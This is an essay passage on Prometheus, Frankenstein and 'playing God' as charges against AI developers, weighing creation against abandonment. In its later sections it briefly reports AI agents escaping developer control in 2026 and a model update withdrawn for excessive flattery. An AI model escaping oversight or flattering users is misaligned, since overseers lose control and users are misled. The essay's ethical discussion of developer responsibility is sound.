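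The claim doesn't yet accuse anyone of a vice. Prometheus gave people skill without justice because he couldn't get justice for them and they would have died without the skill. The fable becomes a charge against an inventor only if we add that he could have waited, or that he knew the restraints were missing and didn't care. An AI developer can plead necessity, as Prometheus could, only if people would be in comparable trouble without AI.

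Protagoras also uses the myth to defend the Athenian practice of listening only to experts on technical questions but letting anybody speak about how to run the city. He thinks this is right because everyone has a share of justice. If he is right, knowing how to build a thing gives the builder no special say in how everyone else should live with it.

Not all scholars trust Protagoras. *Cheaters Win When They Make the Rules* argues that the fable hides a lesson for paying pupils, that justice serves the powerful, who stand above the laws they make. On this reading, the gods who act in the fable all break the rules they stand for, and only Zeus goes unpunished. Protagoras does remark that everyone should claim to be just whether he is or not. But the reading depends heavily on a secret teaching, and the main evidence for that teaching is a teasing comment by Socrates in another dialogue. Still,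 it shows how little control a storyteller has over his moral, since the same fable can be read as a defence of democracy and as a covert message to future tyrants.

### A quarrel over the name

The philosopher Michael Sandel called human enhancement a "Promethean aspiration to remake nature", as part of his argument against mastery, the drive to bring what was once left to chance under deliberate control. Clive Hamilton, an Australian writer, described a "Promethean urge" behind geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the Earth's climate. *Prometheus and the Drive to Mastery*, a reply published on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog in December 2014, argues that both men misread the myth.

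According to the post, Prometheus erred by defying Zeus, a more powerful being, rather than by helping humans control nature. The arts he gave people fall far short of mastery over nature. He also took away their knowledge of the future, which would be strange if he wanted them to be masters. Zeus afterwards let them keep the fire, as if he had lost interest.

The first point is right about Hesiod, but the others are weaker. The post never mentions Pandora, through whom Zeus sent human beings diseases, which suggests he had not lost interest in them. In the play, Prometheus removes people's foresight of their own deaths, but a couple of hundred lines later he boasts of teaching them to read the future from dreams and the flight of birds. Yoking oxen and crossing the sea are substantial steps towards total domination, even if they may fall short of it.

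The post's best argument, which doesn't depend on Greek or on the Prometheus myth, is that Sandel and Hamilton give too little evidence that the people they criticise want mastery at all. A scientist who hopes to prevent one disease, or to cool the planet a little, need not want to control everything.

A reader commented below the post that most educated Westerners get the gist of what Sandel and Hamilton mean "without going into the actual messiness of the myth". The reader added that most Bible stories also have an official meaning that a close reading doesn't support. This seems right as a defence of how Sandel and Hamilton use the word "Promethean", which can come to mean "seeking mastery over nature" whatever Hesiod thought. But then the word only repeats the accusation, and the critic still has to show that the accused seek mastery and that seeking it is bad.

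### Daedalus and Icarus

Ninety years earlier, two British intellectuals had used Greek myth to argue about whether science would benefit people. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave a lecture in Cambridge in 1923 and published it the next year as *Daedalus; or, Science and the future*. "The chemical or physical inventor is always a Prometheus," he wrote. His reason was that people had greeted every great invention, "from fire to flying", as an insult to some god. But biological inventions, he said, struck them as perversions. He asked readers to imagine how milking a cow would look to someone who had never heard of it.

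Haldane thought Prometheus got too much attention. His hero was Daedalus, the craftsman who invented flying and, in Haldane's telling, bred the half-human Minotaur as an experiment in genetics. Daedalus also caused the death of Minos, a son of Zeus, yet the gods neither chained him to a rock nor struck him with a thunderbolt. Haldane concludes that Daedalus was the first to show that "the scientific worker is not concerned with gods". Haldane is joking, but if the gods punish one inventor and ignore a worse one, their punishments are no evidence of who deserved them.

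Haldane anticipated a better objection that doesn't depend on gods. People might say that man armed with science is "like a baby with a box of matches". He replies that the danger teaches people, because applied science generally magnifies an injustice until ordinary people find it intolerable and end it. His example is war. Idealists had preached against it for centuries and achieved nothing, but then chemists and engineers made it so terrible that governments had to form the League of Nations. He admits that the lesson might take another world war or two, and that such a war might delay world government by a couple of thousand years, which he says is nothing to a geologist. He calls the prospect hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers".

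Haldane accepts Protagoras's order of events, in which power comes first and justice later. But he has no Zeus to send justice, so he relies on catastrophe to make people develop it themselves.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied with *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924). Daedalus taught his son Icarus to fly, and Icarus died through his own rashness. Russell feared that the populations "whom modern men of science have taught to fly" would meet the same fate. His long experience of governments made him expect rulers to use science to strengthen dominant groups. He compared people to domestic dogs, which overeat because they inherited the appetite of wolves that rarely found enough food. People have likewise inherited rivalry, he argued, and science has given them the means to indulge it. But it has not given them "more self-control, more kindliness", or more ability to discount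 their passions when deciding what to do.

Russell considers whether science could supply the kindliness as well. He imagines physiologists kidnapping the world's rulers and injecting them with a substance that makes them benevolent. But he says only physiologists who were already kind would do this, and the rest would rather take money and titles for making soldiers fiercer.

The two men agreed that power had grown faster than morality and that the way out was some form of world government. Russell expected world government to come by force, perhaps through American domination, and wondered whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable. They disagreed mainly over whether great power eventually frightens people into restraining it. The outbreak of a second world war in 1939, despite the League, counts against Haldane, although he had allowed for another war. The founding of the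 United Nations afterwards counts a little in his favour.

Russell's myth suits his argument less well than Haldane's suits his. Icarus died of his own rashness, whereas Russell mostly expected peoples to suffer for their leaders' rivalries. The inventor in the story is Icarus's father, who lands safely. The reader who commented on the Oxford post also blamed the boy's death on his own actions, "not the hubris of dad".

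### Builders who chose the name

Some people in AI have named their own projects after Prometheus. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta was building a very large AI data centre called Prometheus and would follow it with another called Hyperion. Later that year The New York Times reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was helping to run Project Prometheus, a start-up that would apply AI to engineering and manufacturing.

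An accuser would need much better evidence of hubris than a name, and neither Zuckerberg nor Bezos seems to have explained the choice in any detail. Zuckerberg spoke of "titan clusters", and Hyperion was a Titan too, so Meta may have wanted names that sounded big. Bezos may have been thinking of the Prometheus who taught people every craft, which would suit a company interested in manufacturing. A man who names his company after the benefactor of the human race might have a high opinion of himself, or he might have liked the sound of the name.

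### What a myth can add to an argument

The 2022 article *Political, All Too Political* notes that Protagoras presents his fable as strictly interchangeable with a reasoned account. Someone who says that AI developers are repeating the fault of Prometheus should likewise be able to state the charge without the myth. Otherwise, he is only expressing alarm. He might mean that developers are provoking dangers that will fall on other people, or that they are handing out power before anyone can govern it. A developer can answer either of those charges.

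Before that point, a myth can still help people notice a possibility they had overlooked, as Protagoras's fable does by separating skill from justice. It can also lead them to ask about someone the argument had left out, such as the mortals in Hesiod, who suffer because of a quarrel between gods.

But no myth can show that the possibility is likely, because its author decides what happens. Hesiod had Zeus send Pandora, but another poet could have had him forgive everyone and let them keep the meat. The punishment doesn't prove that Prometheus did wrong, either. The eagle eats his liver in Hesiod, where he is a swindler, and is due to eat it in the play, where he is the only friend the human race has.

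## Whether Frankenstein's fault was creation or abandonment

In Hesiod, Plato and the Greek tragedy *Prometheus Bound*, Prometheus equips human beings but does not make them. Later writers, including the Roman poet Ovid, described him moulding the first people from earth. That version probably inspired the subtitle of Shelley's *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus*, since her title page quotes Adam, in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, asking his Maker whether he ever requested to be moulded from clay. A note in the University of Virginia's annotated edition, *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*, instead compares Victor Frankenstein to the Prometheus of the tragedy, as a creator who finds his creation wretched. But that Prometheus created nobody and is chained to a rock for helping people, while Victor makes a living being and runs away from it.

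Anyone who uses Frankenstein's name as an accusation might be blaming him for making the creature or for abandoning it. The difference matters to someone already building something powerful, because it determines whether they should stop building it or stay with it.

### The case against making the creature

Victor is a student at Ingolstadt who discovers how to give life to dead matter. He works alone for nearly two years and builds a man eight feet tall, but when it opens its eyes he is so horrified that he rushes out of the room. The creature, whom he never names, teaches himself to speak. People who see him throw stones and shoot at him, and he kills Victor's young brother. The creature then asks Victor for a mate. Victor agrees and begins to build her, but changes his mind and tears her to pieces, and the creature kills Victor's best friend and his bride. Victor pursues him to the Arctic,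 where he dies after telling the story to Robert Walton, an explorer trying to reach the North Pole.

Victor himself blames the act of creation, at least at first. He tells Walton to learn from him how dangerous knowledge is, and says that a man who believes his home town is the whole world is far happier than one "who aspires to become greater than his nature will allow". If this is the moral, Victor was wrong to make the creature at all, and would have been just as wrong if it had turned out handsome and he had loved it.

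Victor's motives don't excuse him. He wanted honour from people who did not exist yet, imagining that "a new species would bless me as its creator and source" and that no father could deserve his child's gratitude as completely as he would deserve theirs. He was also in a hurry. He first meant to build a man of ordinary size, but the small parts slowed him down, so he made everything bigger. He considered starting with a simpler animal but decided against it because his first success had made him overconfident. One could object to his vanity and haste without thinking that making life is wrong.

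Elsewhere Victor offers a standard that needs neither a god nor a fixed human nature. A study is "unlawful", he says, if it tends to weaken your affections and spoil your taste for simple pleasures. He claims that if everyone had followed this rule, Europeans would have discovered America more gradually and would not have destroyed the empires of Mexico and Peru. An accuser could check whether someone breaks the rule. Victor plainly broke it, since he stopped writing to his father. But a doctor who neglects her family during an epidemic breaks it too, and few people would call her work unlawful.

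Shelley also probably didn't mean readers to take Victor's word for the moral. In the 1818 preface, written in her voice, her husband Percy warns readers not to assume that the hero's opinions are always the author's. Victor doesn't stick to his opinion either. When Walton's sailors, stuck in the ice, ask Walton to turn south if the ship gets free, Victor urges them to "be men, or be more than men". On his deathbed he advises Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, then immediately questions his own advice because "another may succeed". Walton does turn back, because he can't bring himself to lead unwilling men into danger. He complains of cowardice and injustice, but he is the only person in the book who gives up a great project at the request of the people it endangers.

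The theatre did much to promote the view that Victor Frankenstein's fault was creating the creature. Richard Brinsley Peake named the fault in the title of his play, *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein*, which opened in London in 1823. He also made the creature mute. In the novel, about a third of the text is in the creature's words, much of it about what Victor owes him, so people who only saw the play missed the main evidence that Victor's fault was abandonment.

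In her introduction to the revised 1831 edition, Shelley said that any human attempt to mock the work of the Creator of the world would have a supremely frightful effect. This treats creating life as crossing a divine limit, and readers who think the novel is about presumption can fairly cite it. But the same introduction also describes the maker rushing away from his work, hoping that the spark of life will go out if he leaves it alone. Shelley felt more kindly toward her own creation, the novel, than Victor did toward his. *Womb and Doom* (Briggle, 2018) quotes her bidding her "hideous progeny go forth and prosper".

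### The case against leaving him

On the night he comes to life, the creature finds Victor's bed, lifts the curtain and stretches out a hand. Victor runs downstairs and spends the night in the courtyard. Running away in a panic is forgivable. But the next day he goes back, finds his rooms empty and claps his hands for joy. By then he has had a night to think, and he knows that the creature, who is eight feet tall and a day old, is loose in the town. Victor doesn't look for him, either then or after recovering from the long fever that follows.

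When they meet again, on a glacier above Chamonix, the creature tells Victor, "I ought to be thy Adam", but says he is more like the fallen angel, whom his maker drives from joy for no misdeed. He argues that he was good at first and that misery made him a fiend. He offers to do his duty to Victor and to everyone else if Victor will do his duty to him.

The creature's account is the testimony of a murderer with something to gain, but it is specific. He says he stole food at night from a poor family until he saw that they were going hungry, then stopped and cut firewood for them instead. Later he pulled a drowning girl out of a river, and the man with her shot him. Victor doesn't call these stories lies, though he has good reason to. He admits that he felt for the first time what a creator owes his creature, and when he is dying he still says that he had a duty to ensure the creature's happiness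 as far as he could.

Victor also deserts everybody who might meet the creature. After his brother's murder he leaves for England without warning his family, though he reflects that they do not know their enemy exists and have no protection against him. Even someone who thinks Victor owed the creature nothing could blame him for this.

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, reads the novel as being mainly about desertion, the plight of things that people have created "but not in a context of sufficient care". Victor supposes that inventing something powerful is enough, and gives no thought to where it will fit among human beings. Winner thinks whole societies do this, partly because devices are meant to be used without thinking about how they work. He adds that Victor is at first sure that his artefact will be perfect, and later sure that it is a disaster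 about which nothing can be done. Either belief gives Victor an excuse to do no more work on it.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argues in *Love Your Monsters*, an essay on environmental politics, that Dr Frankenstein committed his crime when he "abandoned the creature to itself", not when he invented it through "hubris and high technology" (passage reprinted on the website Autonomies). The essay's publisher, the Breakthrough Institute, concludes in its summary, *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, that we should love and raise our technologies as though they were our children. Latour (2015) later said he had been comparing Victor's flight with the way people on both left and right react to ecological trouble, and he spoke of Victor's "total hypocrisy".

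If Latour is right that Victor's fault was abandoning his creature, then *Frankenstein* is a poor example of overreaching. But abandonment is close to *hybris* as Cairns understands it. Victor misjudges his own claim to honour when he expects a whole species to thank him, and so he overlooks the claim that its only member has on him.

Winner is sometimes too kind to the creature, as when he writes that it "unintentionally" caused the boy's death. In the novel the creature hears the name Frankenstein, tells the child that he will be the first victim, grips his throat to silence him, and exults over the body. He then plants the boy's locket on a young servant, whom the court hangs. Neglect may explain these acts, but it doesn't make them accidental. Victor's care might not have been enough either, since the villagers would still have thrown stones. The creature says it would have been, and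 that he would make peace with all mankind for the sake of one person who was kind to him, but nobody tests the claim.

Winner also takes the lines from Milton as the best statement of his theme. Yet in those lines Adam asks whether he requested to be made, and a child could ask even the most devoted parent the same question.

In *Love Your Scapegoats*, Clive Hamilton, a critic of geoengineering, attacks Latour by rewriting the plot of *Frankenstein*. In his version, the true creator is Victor's chemistry teacher, Professor Waldman, and Victor is only his anxious assistant. Victor flees and has a breakdown, while Waldman stays and glories in what he has made. Latour would scold Victor for not loving the monster, yet Victor is the only one in the room who has noticed that something is wrong. Waldman is a good choice of villain because in Shelley's novel this gentle and likeable man tells Victor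 that the labours of men of genius "scarcely ever fail in ultimately turning to the solid advantage of mankind".

This is a good objection to the word "love", but a weaker one to the idea of care. A parent who adores a violent son and rejects all criticism of him has not abandoned him, but isn't properly looking after him or protecting the neighbours. Caring for a creation has to include being willing to see that it is dangerous, and sometimes to restrain it.

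### The second creature

Both accusations bear on Victor's decision about the mate. He has promised to make her because he thought justice to the creature and to the rest of humanity required it, and also, he admits, because he had weighed the creature's threats. He rents a hut on a remote island in Orkney and gets a good way into the work. One evening, when the light is too poor to continue, he sits and thinks about the consequences, apparently for the first time.

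Victor stops making the female creature for several reasons. He knows as little about her character as he once knew about the first creature's, and she might be "ten thousand times more malignant". The first creature has sworn to leave human society, but she has not, and she may refuse to honour an agreement made before she existed. The two may hate each other, or she may leave him for the superior beauty of man, and he would be alone again with a new grievance. Worst of all, they may have children, whose descendants could endanger the human race. Victor asks whether he has the right, for his own benefit, to inflict this curse on "everlasting generations".

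The creature's case is also strong. He says that his vices come from "a forced solitude that I abhor", so a companion would remove their cause. He proposes to go with her to the wilds of South America and live on acorns and berries. He asks why he should be alone when every man finds a wife and every beast has a mate. He also threatens revenge if Frankenstein refuses.

One can set this out as a choice under uncertainty. Let $p$ be the chance that making the mate leads to the catastrophe Victor fears, and $C$ the harm if it does. Let $D$ be the extra harm he should expect from the creature's revenge if he refuses, and $H$ the happiness that the two creatures would lose. If only expected harm matters, he should refuse when

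$$p \times C > D + H.$$

About a billion people were alive when Shelley wrote. If $C$ is the death of them all, a one-in-a-million chance of $C$ is a thousand expected deaths, not counting future generations. The creature acting alone seems unlikely to kill that many. Victor reasons in much this way when he is dying, saying that his duties to other humans outweighed his duty to the creature because more happiness or misery was at stake.

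Nobody knows what $p$ is. When $C$ is large enough, even a tiny, made-up value of $p$ will settle the matter, and the same reasoning would rule out many other things people do. Victor does have some evidence, since the only being he ever made became a murderer. But he deserted that being after making it, so he can't tell from this case whether the creation or the desertion did the damage. A creature he had brought up might have been quite different. He is in no position to find out, because he can hardly bear to be near such a creature.

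Frankenstein doesn't look hard for an alternative to finishing the female creature or destroying her. He is assembling her himself, so he could perhaps have made her unable to bear children. He could also have offered the creature his own company, or asked someone else what to do. He admits that, once he had resolved not to make another, he banished from his mind "every thought that could lead to a different conclusion". Although he had been reasoning quite carefully, he destroys her in a passion after looking up and seeing the creature grinning at the window.

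Victor was probably still right to refuse to make a second creature. The bargain required him to hand a newborn mind to a killer, send them both to South America, and never see either again. This would have been a second desertion, on a larger scale. The people there, who would have had to live with the results, had no say in it. Someone who blames Victor for abandoning his first creature therefore has good reason to oppose his making another.

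Victor's refusal to make the creature a companion had worse consequences than he expected. The creature said, "I shall be with you on your wedding-night", and Victor assumed that he was the target. The creature killed Victor's friend Clerval and then his bride, Elizabeth. Victor had asked whether he had a right to risk other people's lives for his own peace, and he answered well, but his refusal also put particular people in danger, and he didn't warn them.

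The question Victor asks in the hut is the one he should have asked before he made anything. In the laboratory he never wondered what the creature would be like or where it would live. This supports a version of the first accusation that does not depend on limits on human nature. It is wrong to make a being that may suffer or do harm if you cannot or will not look after what follows, for the same reason that it is wrong to make a promise you cannot keep. On this version, creation and abandonment are hardly separate faults, because Victor was already at fault in the laboratory for having no plan to stay with the creature.

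### What developers would have to do

If Victor's fault was making the creature at all, an AI developer whose work resembles his should stop. If his fault was abandoning it, the developer should stay, and closing the company might make things worse because people would still be using its models with nobody looking after them. Vance makes both demands in his remarks.

In November 2025, when Guillermo del Toro's film of the novel was new on Netflix, The Star's opinion piece *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?* applied the desertion reading to AI. It says the lesson is "don't walk away from what you create", and places the decisive choice after creation. A developer could find this too comfortable, because it seems to let him build anything as long as he is attentive later. Victor's evening in Orkney shows why some of that attention has to come before creation.

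Some of what developers do looks like care. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for Claude, describing the character and values it wants the model to have, and OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Victor gave his creature nothing of the kind. The creature got his moral education from *Paradise Lost*, Plutarch and a novel by Goethe, which he found by chance. A constitution is some evidence that a company has thought about how its model should behave among people, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because writing down how you hope a child will turn out isn't the same as raising it. It would be stronger evidence if the company also tested whether the model behaves as the document describes, published the failures, and delayed a product because of them.

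Monitoring after release is better evidence that a company hasn't abandoned its system, since it costs money and can turn up unwelcome facts. Victor lost sight of his creature for about two years and learned what it had been doing only when it told him. A company that watches for misuse and malfunction will usually find out sooner. But companies also watch their customers for commercial reasons, and monitoring alone doesn't fix the problems it finds. The charge of abandonment therefore depends on whether the company acts on what it learns, even when that is expensive, and whether it tells the people at risk.

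A withdrawn model is harder to interpret. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of release because the model had become absurdly flattering. This looks like care for users, though a sceptic will say that the product was also embarrassing and that more testing would have caught the problem. Other withdrawals may just save money. Keeping a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, is more like Frankenstein leaving the second creature unfinished. It may be right, but it shows restraint about releasing models rather than care for those already released.

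Victor owed his creature care because it could be lonely and cold, and he also had a duty to the people it might hurt. Whether any AI system can suffer is an open question, and Latour's advice to treat technologies as children doesn't answer it. Even a developer who is sure that his model feels nothing still has a duty to the people it may hurt.

It would then be desertion for a developer to learn that a model is doing serious harm and leave it running without telling anyone, or to stop maintaining a system that people still rely on without giving them notice or help. It would also be desertion to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which let others run their own copies) without first asking what to do if the model proved dangerous, since the developer can't recall the copies. Publishing weights is not desertion in itself, because the developer may have tested the model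 carefully and have good reason to think that the benefits are worth the loss of control. A single lapse, such as Victor's flight down the stairs, would not show a vice, but his years of silence afterwards look like a disposition.

One could check these things, so a developer could be cleared of them. That is an advantage over the charge of seeking to be greater than one's nature allows, because it is hard to see how anyone could disprove that charge.

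### Responsibility without control

All of this assumes that a developer who stays can do some good. The creature is bigger, faster and hardier than Victor, and in Orkney he tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master". If AI systems come to outmatch the people who make them, telling those people to remain responsible may do as little good as telling Victor to control the creature. The worry isn't purely literary, since AI agents escaped their developers' control in 2026.

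Winner quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who argued that a programmer may set up a system whose limits he doesn't understand, and that he then has neither full knowledge of what it will do nor "full responsibility and credit" for it. Minsky was mostly thinking about credit, as when a program plays checkers better than its author. Winner asked what would stop such a program from becoming lethal, and noted that on Minsky's view nobody would be fully responsible if it did.

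Latour's defenders can reply that his argument never depended on control. According to Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?*, he holds that no amount of technical progress will give us total control. Parents don't have it either, and we still expect them to bring up their children. But a developer of superintelligence would lack two assurances that parents have: a very long record of how children turn out, and a limit on how much damage one badly brought-up child can do.

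Minsky's argument fails for a simpler reason. We blame a man who lets a tiger out in a town for letting it out, even though he can't control it or predict whom it will attack. Likewise, a developer who can foresee that he won't be able to control a system is answerable for deciding to build it, because that was his last chance to decide anything. For some creations, then, the duty to stay responsible becomes a duty not to start, and The Star is wrong in those cases to place the decisive choice after creation. Winner himself comes close to this when he says that using a technology at all often matters far more than how one uses it.

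A developer may not be able to foresee that he can't control what he is making, and may find out only when it is already loose. He would still have duties that don't require control, such as telling people what he has made and what it can do, helping those who are trying to contain it, and paying for the damage. Victor may have been unable to stop the creature on his wedding night, but he could have warned Elizabeth beforehand instead of promising to tell her his secret the day after the wedding.

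## What "playing God" can mean

Mary Shelley presumably meant her warning about mocking the Creator's work literally. When people now accuse a scientist of "playing God", it is often unclear whether they mean it in a religious sense. Some mean that the scientist is doing what only God should do, and others only that he is attempting something beyond his knowledge or ability. In the early 1980s a US government commission tried to work out what the phrase meant, because three religious leaders had used it in a letter about genetic engineering.

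### The letter of 1980

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism, a bacterium that eats oil. On 20 June the general secretaries of the National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference responded with a joint letter. They wrote that some people would always want to "correct" other people's minds and societies by genetic means, and would soon have the tools to do so. They warned that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before."

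Most of what they wrote did not depend on belief in God. They asked who would decide what was good for human beings, who would control the experiments, and who would bear the harm if something went wrong. They pointed out that a government can ban a dangerous chemical such as the pesticide DDT, but that nobody may be able to "recall" a self-reproducing organism. They doubted that companies would set profit aside, and they asked for public regulation rather than a halt to the research.

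The letter mixes four complaints, and people who use the phrase still do. The first is ignorance, because the person acting knows too little to foresee what he will cause. The second is lack of control, because he may be unable to stop or undo what he starts. The third is lack of authority, because he may have no right to make this decision for the people it affects. The fourth is trespass, the complaint that the role belongs to God and no human being should take it, however wise, capable or well authorised.

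To find out whether someone is complaining of trespass, one can ask them to imagine a scientist who knows exactly what will happen, can reverse it at any time, and has the informed consent of everyone concerned. If they still think the scientist is playing God, they mean trespass.

### The Commission's answer

The President's Commission, a panel that advised the US government on medical ethics, published *Splicing Life* in 1982. The panel asked the three religious organisations for scholars who could explain what was specifically theological about their worry. None of these scholars said that gene splicing was wrong in itself. They described human beings as, in some sense, co-creators with God, with a duty as well as a right to use their powers for human benefit.

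Other religious authorities took a similar view. Pope John Paul II told a meeting of scientists in October 1982 that he supported gene splicing to help people with chromosomal diseases, but he condemned experiments on human embryos. The National Council of Churches (1986), whose general secretary had signed the letter, later called genetic engineering one of the most significant scientific achievements in history. Christianity Today's *Should Christians Oppose Genetic Engineering?* reports that Lewis Bird of the Christian Medical Society told an evangelical conference that stewardship of creation included "the reshaping of the organisms of life". Ordinary believers may have been less relaxed than their scholars. A theological essay on the website Counterbalance cites a 58% majority who thought that altering human genes was against God's will.

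The President's Commission found no religious prohibition, so it looked for other meanings of the phrase. Some people who talk of playing God are expressing awe that humans might soon understand how life works, which is not an objection to the research. Others mean that scientists are interfering with nature, but an optician who prescribes glasses interferes with nature too. In another sense, nobody can interfere with nature, because gene splicing obeys natural laws like everything else. The Commission noted that some religious thinkers consider it hubris even to suppose that humans could break those laws, since only God works miracles.

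A third group objects to making new forms of life, especially by mixing species. The Commission replied that anyone who thinks this is wrong in itself must also condemn mules and tangelos (a cross between a tangerine and a grapefruit). It took the objection to human-animal hybrids more seriously, because people might breed them as "virtual slaves". The more intelligent and sensitive the hybrids were, the more useful they would be, and the worse it would be to own them. But this worry, much like the complaint against Victor Frankenstein, is about how people would treat the creature, and it doesn't depend on there being a God either.

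The Commission kept the complaint about ignorance. It thought the "rational kernel" of the warning was that people often know how to do something without knowing what will result, or without the wisdom to cope with the results. It compared this to the Greek advice to know oneself, which Oceanus gives Prometheus in the play. Understood this way, the warning is a reason to be careful with a new technology, but it cannot show that the technology is wrong.

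This is a sensible reading, but it leaves out much of what the three leaders had asked. Even a scientist who could foresee everything would still have to answer "Who shall determine how human good is best served". The Commission responded to this question elsewhere in the report by proposing an oversight body that geneticists would not dominate, so that society could give something like a patient's "informed consent". It didn't connect this proposal with the words "playing God".

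### Ignorance or arrogance?

Ruth Chadwick, a British bioethicist, examined the phrase carefully in her 1989 essay "Playing God". She noticed that people use it in two settings: they accuse a doctor who decides which patient lives of claiming God's complete knowledge, and they accuse the makers of a new technology of trying to rival God's power. *'Playing God' and 'Vexing Nature'* (Kirkham, 2006) describes her essay in detail.

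If playing God means going beyond a limit, somebody has to say what the limit is. Chadwick rejected limits set by a god as a basis for morality, because even people who agreed that God exists and that his will is sacred would struggle to find out what he wills. She then considered limits set by nature, since some actions could destroy the living world we depend on. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't give a clear line, because most of what humans do damages nature a little. That left limits that people set for themselves by thinking about consequences. She added that the consequences are unusually hard to assess when an action goes beyond all previous human powers, because nobody has seen its results before. Chadwick therefore defended the charge of playing God as a complaint that people don't know what their actions will do, but rejected it as a complaint that they have crossed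 a forbidden line.

Kirkham, an Australian philosopher, thinks Chadwick has changed the subject, because people who find a technology too risky can say so. In a British survey that Kirkham cites, 70% of respondents thought genetic engineering in food production morally wrong, but only 27% found it frightening, so at least 43% thought it wrong without being frightened. This is good evidence that their objection was not only fear of what would happen. It is weaker evidence that they objected to trespass, because some of them may have been worried about who would own the seeds.

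She also objects that playing God sometimes turns out well and is still playing God. Chadwick can answer that we judge a risk by what the person could have known beforehand, not by how things turned out.

Kirkham herself proposes that the charge expresses doubt about the character and intentions of the person acting. Words such as "meddling" and "dominating" suggest a bad motive, and she thinks people who talk of playing God usually suspect one. This fits Calacanis's remark, which was about how Anthropic's leaders see themselves. It fits the ordinary doctor less well, because people may say she is playing God while admitting that she means well and hates having to choose.

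C. A. J. Coady, another Australian philosopher, comes closer to covering both cases. His "Playing God" (2009) connects the secular form of the charge with unjustified confidence in one's own knowledge, power and virtue. Nobody has complete knowledge or control, so on this view lacking them is not a fault, but acting as if one had them is. Confidence in one's virtue matters too, because someone sure of their own goodness may not see why anybody else should have a say. Coady thus turns the complaints about ignorance and lack of control into a complaint about character, and gives some support to the complaint about authority, without relying on the idea of trespass.

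### Dworkin and the fear of moral free fall

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that none of these readings explained how strongly people felt. His *Prospect* essay *Playing God* (1999) considered the horrified reaction to the cloning of a sheep in Scotland. The European Parliament had declared human cloning a grave violation of human rights that nothing could justify. Dworkin answered the usual objections. The procedure might produce deformed children, but research could reduce that risk, and genetic engineering might prevent many more deformities than it caused. Only the rich might be able to afford it, but the remedy for injustice is redistribution. Parents might all choose the same sort of child, but he thought this unlikely. He concluded that people must be reacting to the thought of playing God, which they held to be wrong whatever its consequences.

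Dworkin begins with a distinction between chance and choice. Part of our lives is given to us, whether by God or by evolution, and we are responsible only for what we do with it. Nobody blames parents for the genes their child got by chance. If parents could choose the genes, they would be responsible for them, even if they decided to leave them alone. Much of our morality depends on where the boundary between chance and choice lies, so a technology that moves it leaves us unsure what to think, a state Dworkin called "moral free fall". He noted that people had also talked of playing God when scientists split the atom and when doctors became able to keep dying patients alive for much longer.

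He argued that genetic engineering terrifies many people because they fear losing their grip on what is wrong, not because they think it is wrong. He thought this fear explained their revulsion but did not justify it. In his view, when we find that our values rest on a false assumption about what we can change, we have to rethink them. He said that people had been playing with fire since Prometheus, and that turning back would be "irresponsible cowardice".

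Dworkin is persuasive about the psychology but too quick with the conclusion. If a new power will leave us unable to judge right and wrong for a while, we have reason to think before we use it, and doing so isn't cowardly. Learning that we could move the boundary also doesn't oblige us to move it. His argument does count against people who treat their revulsion as proof of trespass, since they would feel the same revulsion at a harmless technology that was merely unfamiliar.

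### Ball's case against the phrase

In May 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that his team had made a bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome, and newspapers asked whether he was playing God. The British science writer Philip Ball responded in Prospect with *"Playing God" is a meaningless, dangerous cliché* (2010). He suggested that Venter ask the next person who raised the question what they meant by it.

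There are good reasons to follow this advice. The three religious organisations had been unable, thirty years earlier, to supply a theological objection to gene splicing as such, and Chadwick had looked for a limit and found only ordinary worries about consequences. The philosopher William Grey, whom Kirkham quotes, says that the phrase "does more to obfuscate than to clarify". A cliché like this might also be dangerous, because it lets people condemn a piece of research without giving a reason that its defenders could answer. Schummer (2016), in *'Are You Playing God?'*, points out that chemists have had to put up with it for much of their history.

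But a phrase with several meanings isn't meaningless. *Is playing God just a meaningless phrase* (2010), a reply to Ball on an Oxford ethics blog, agrees that people who use the phrase should explain what they mean. It argues that playing God can be an independent objection in a religious sense, but that in a secular sense it reduces to other objections, such as a worry about unforeseen consequences or about a child's right to an open future.

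The Oxford philosophers Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu used the phrase as a description. In their comment on Venter for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, they wrote that synthetic biologists were playing God more effectively than earlier genetic engineers had, because they were designing life and not just tinkering with it. Venter could have agreed and continued his work. To turn the description into an accusation, a critic has to explain why designing life is worse than tinkering with it.

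### The Tower of Babel

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence", gives the fullest religious account of what might be wrong with the ambitions of AI's builders. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which dealt with the condition of workers in the industrial age. The Vatican published it ten days later.

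Leo accepts that innovation can be a way of taking part in creation (paragraph 111), which is close to what the scholars told the President's Commission about co-creators. But he denies that technical power gives anyone a right to govern (paragraph 110). This is the complaint about authority, and Protagoras could easily have accepted it even though he could not say whether the gods exist.

Leo's warning about a "Babel syndrome" (paragraphs 7–10) is more distinctively religious. In the Book of Genesis, people who all speak one language decide to build a city with a tower that reaches heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their speech and scatters them. Leo is criticizing domination and the self-sufficiency of people who suppose they need nobody above them. His criticism of "Promethean dreams" (paragraph 128) seems aimed at the same attitude, not at the Prometheus who taught people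 to count and mix medicines.

Babel is unusual because trespass is the only one of the four complaints that applies to it. The builders know what they are doing, and God himself says that nothing they propose will be beyond them. The tower injures no one. Nobody in the story objects to it, so the builders have not forced their plan on an unwilling public. A reader who doesn't believe in God may well ask what the builders did wrong.

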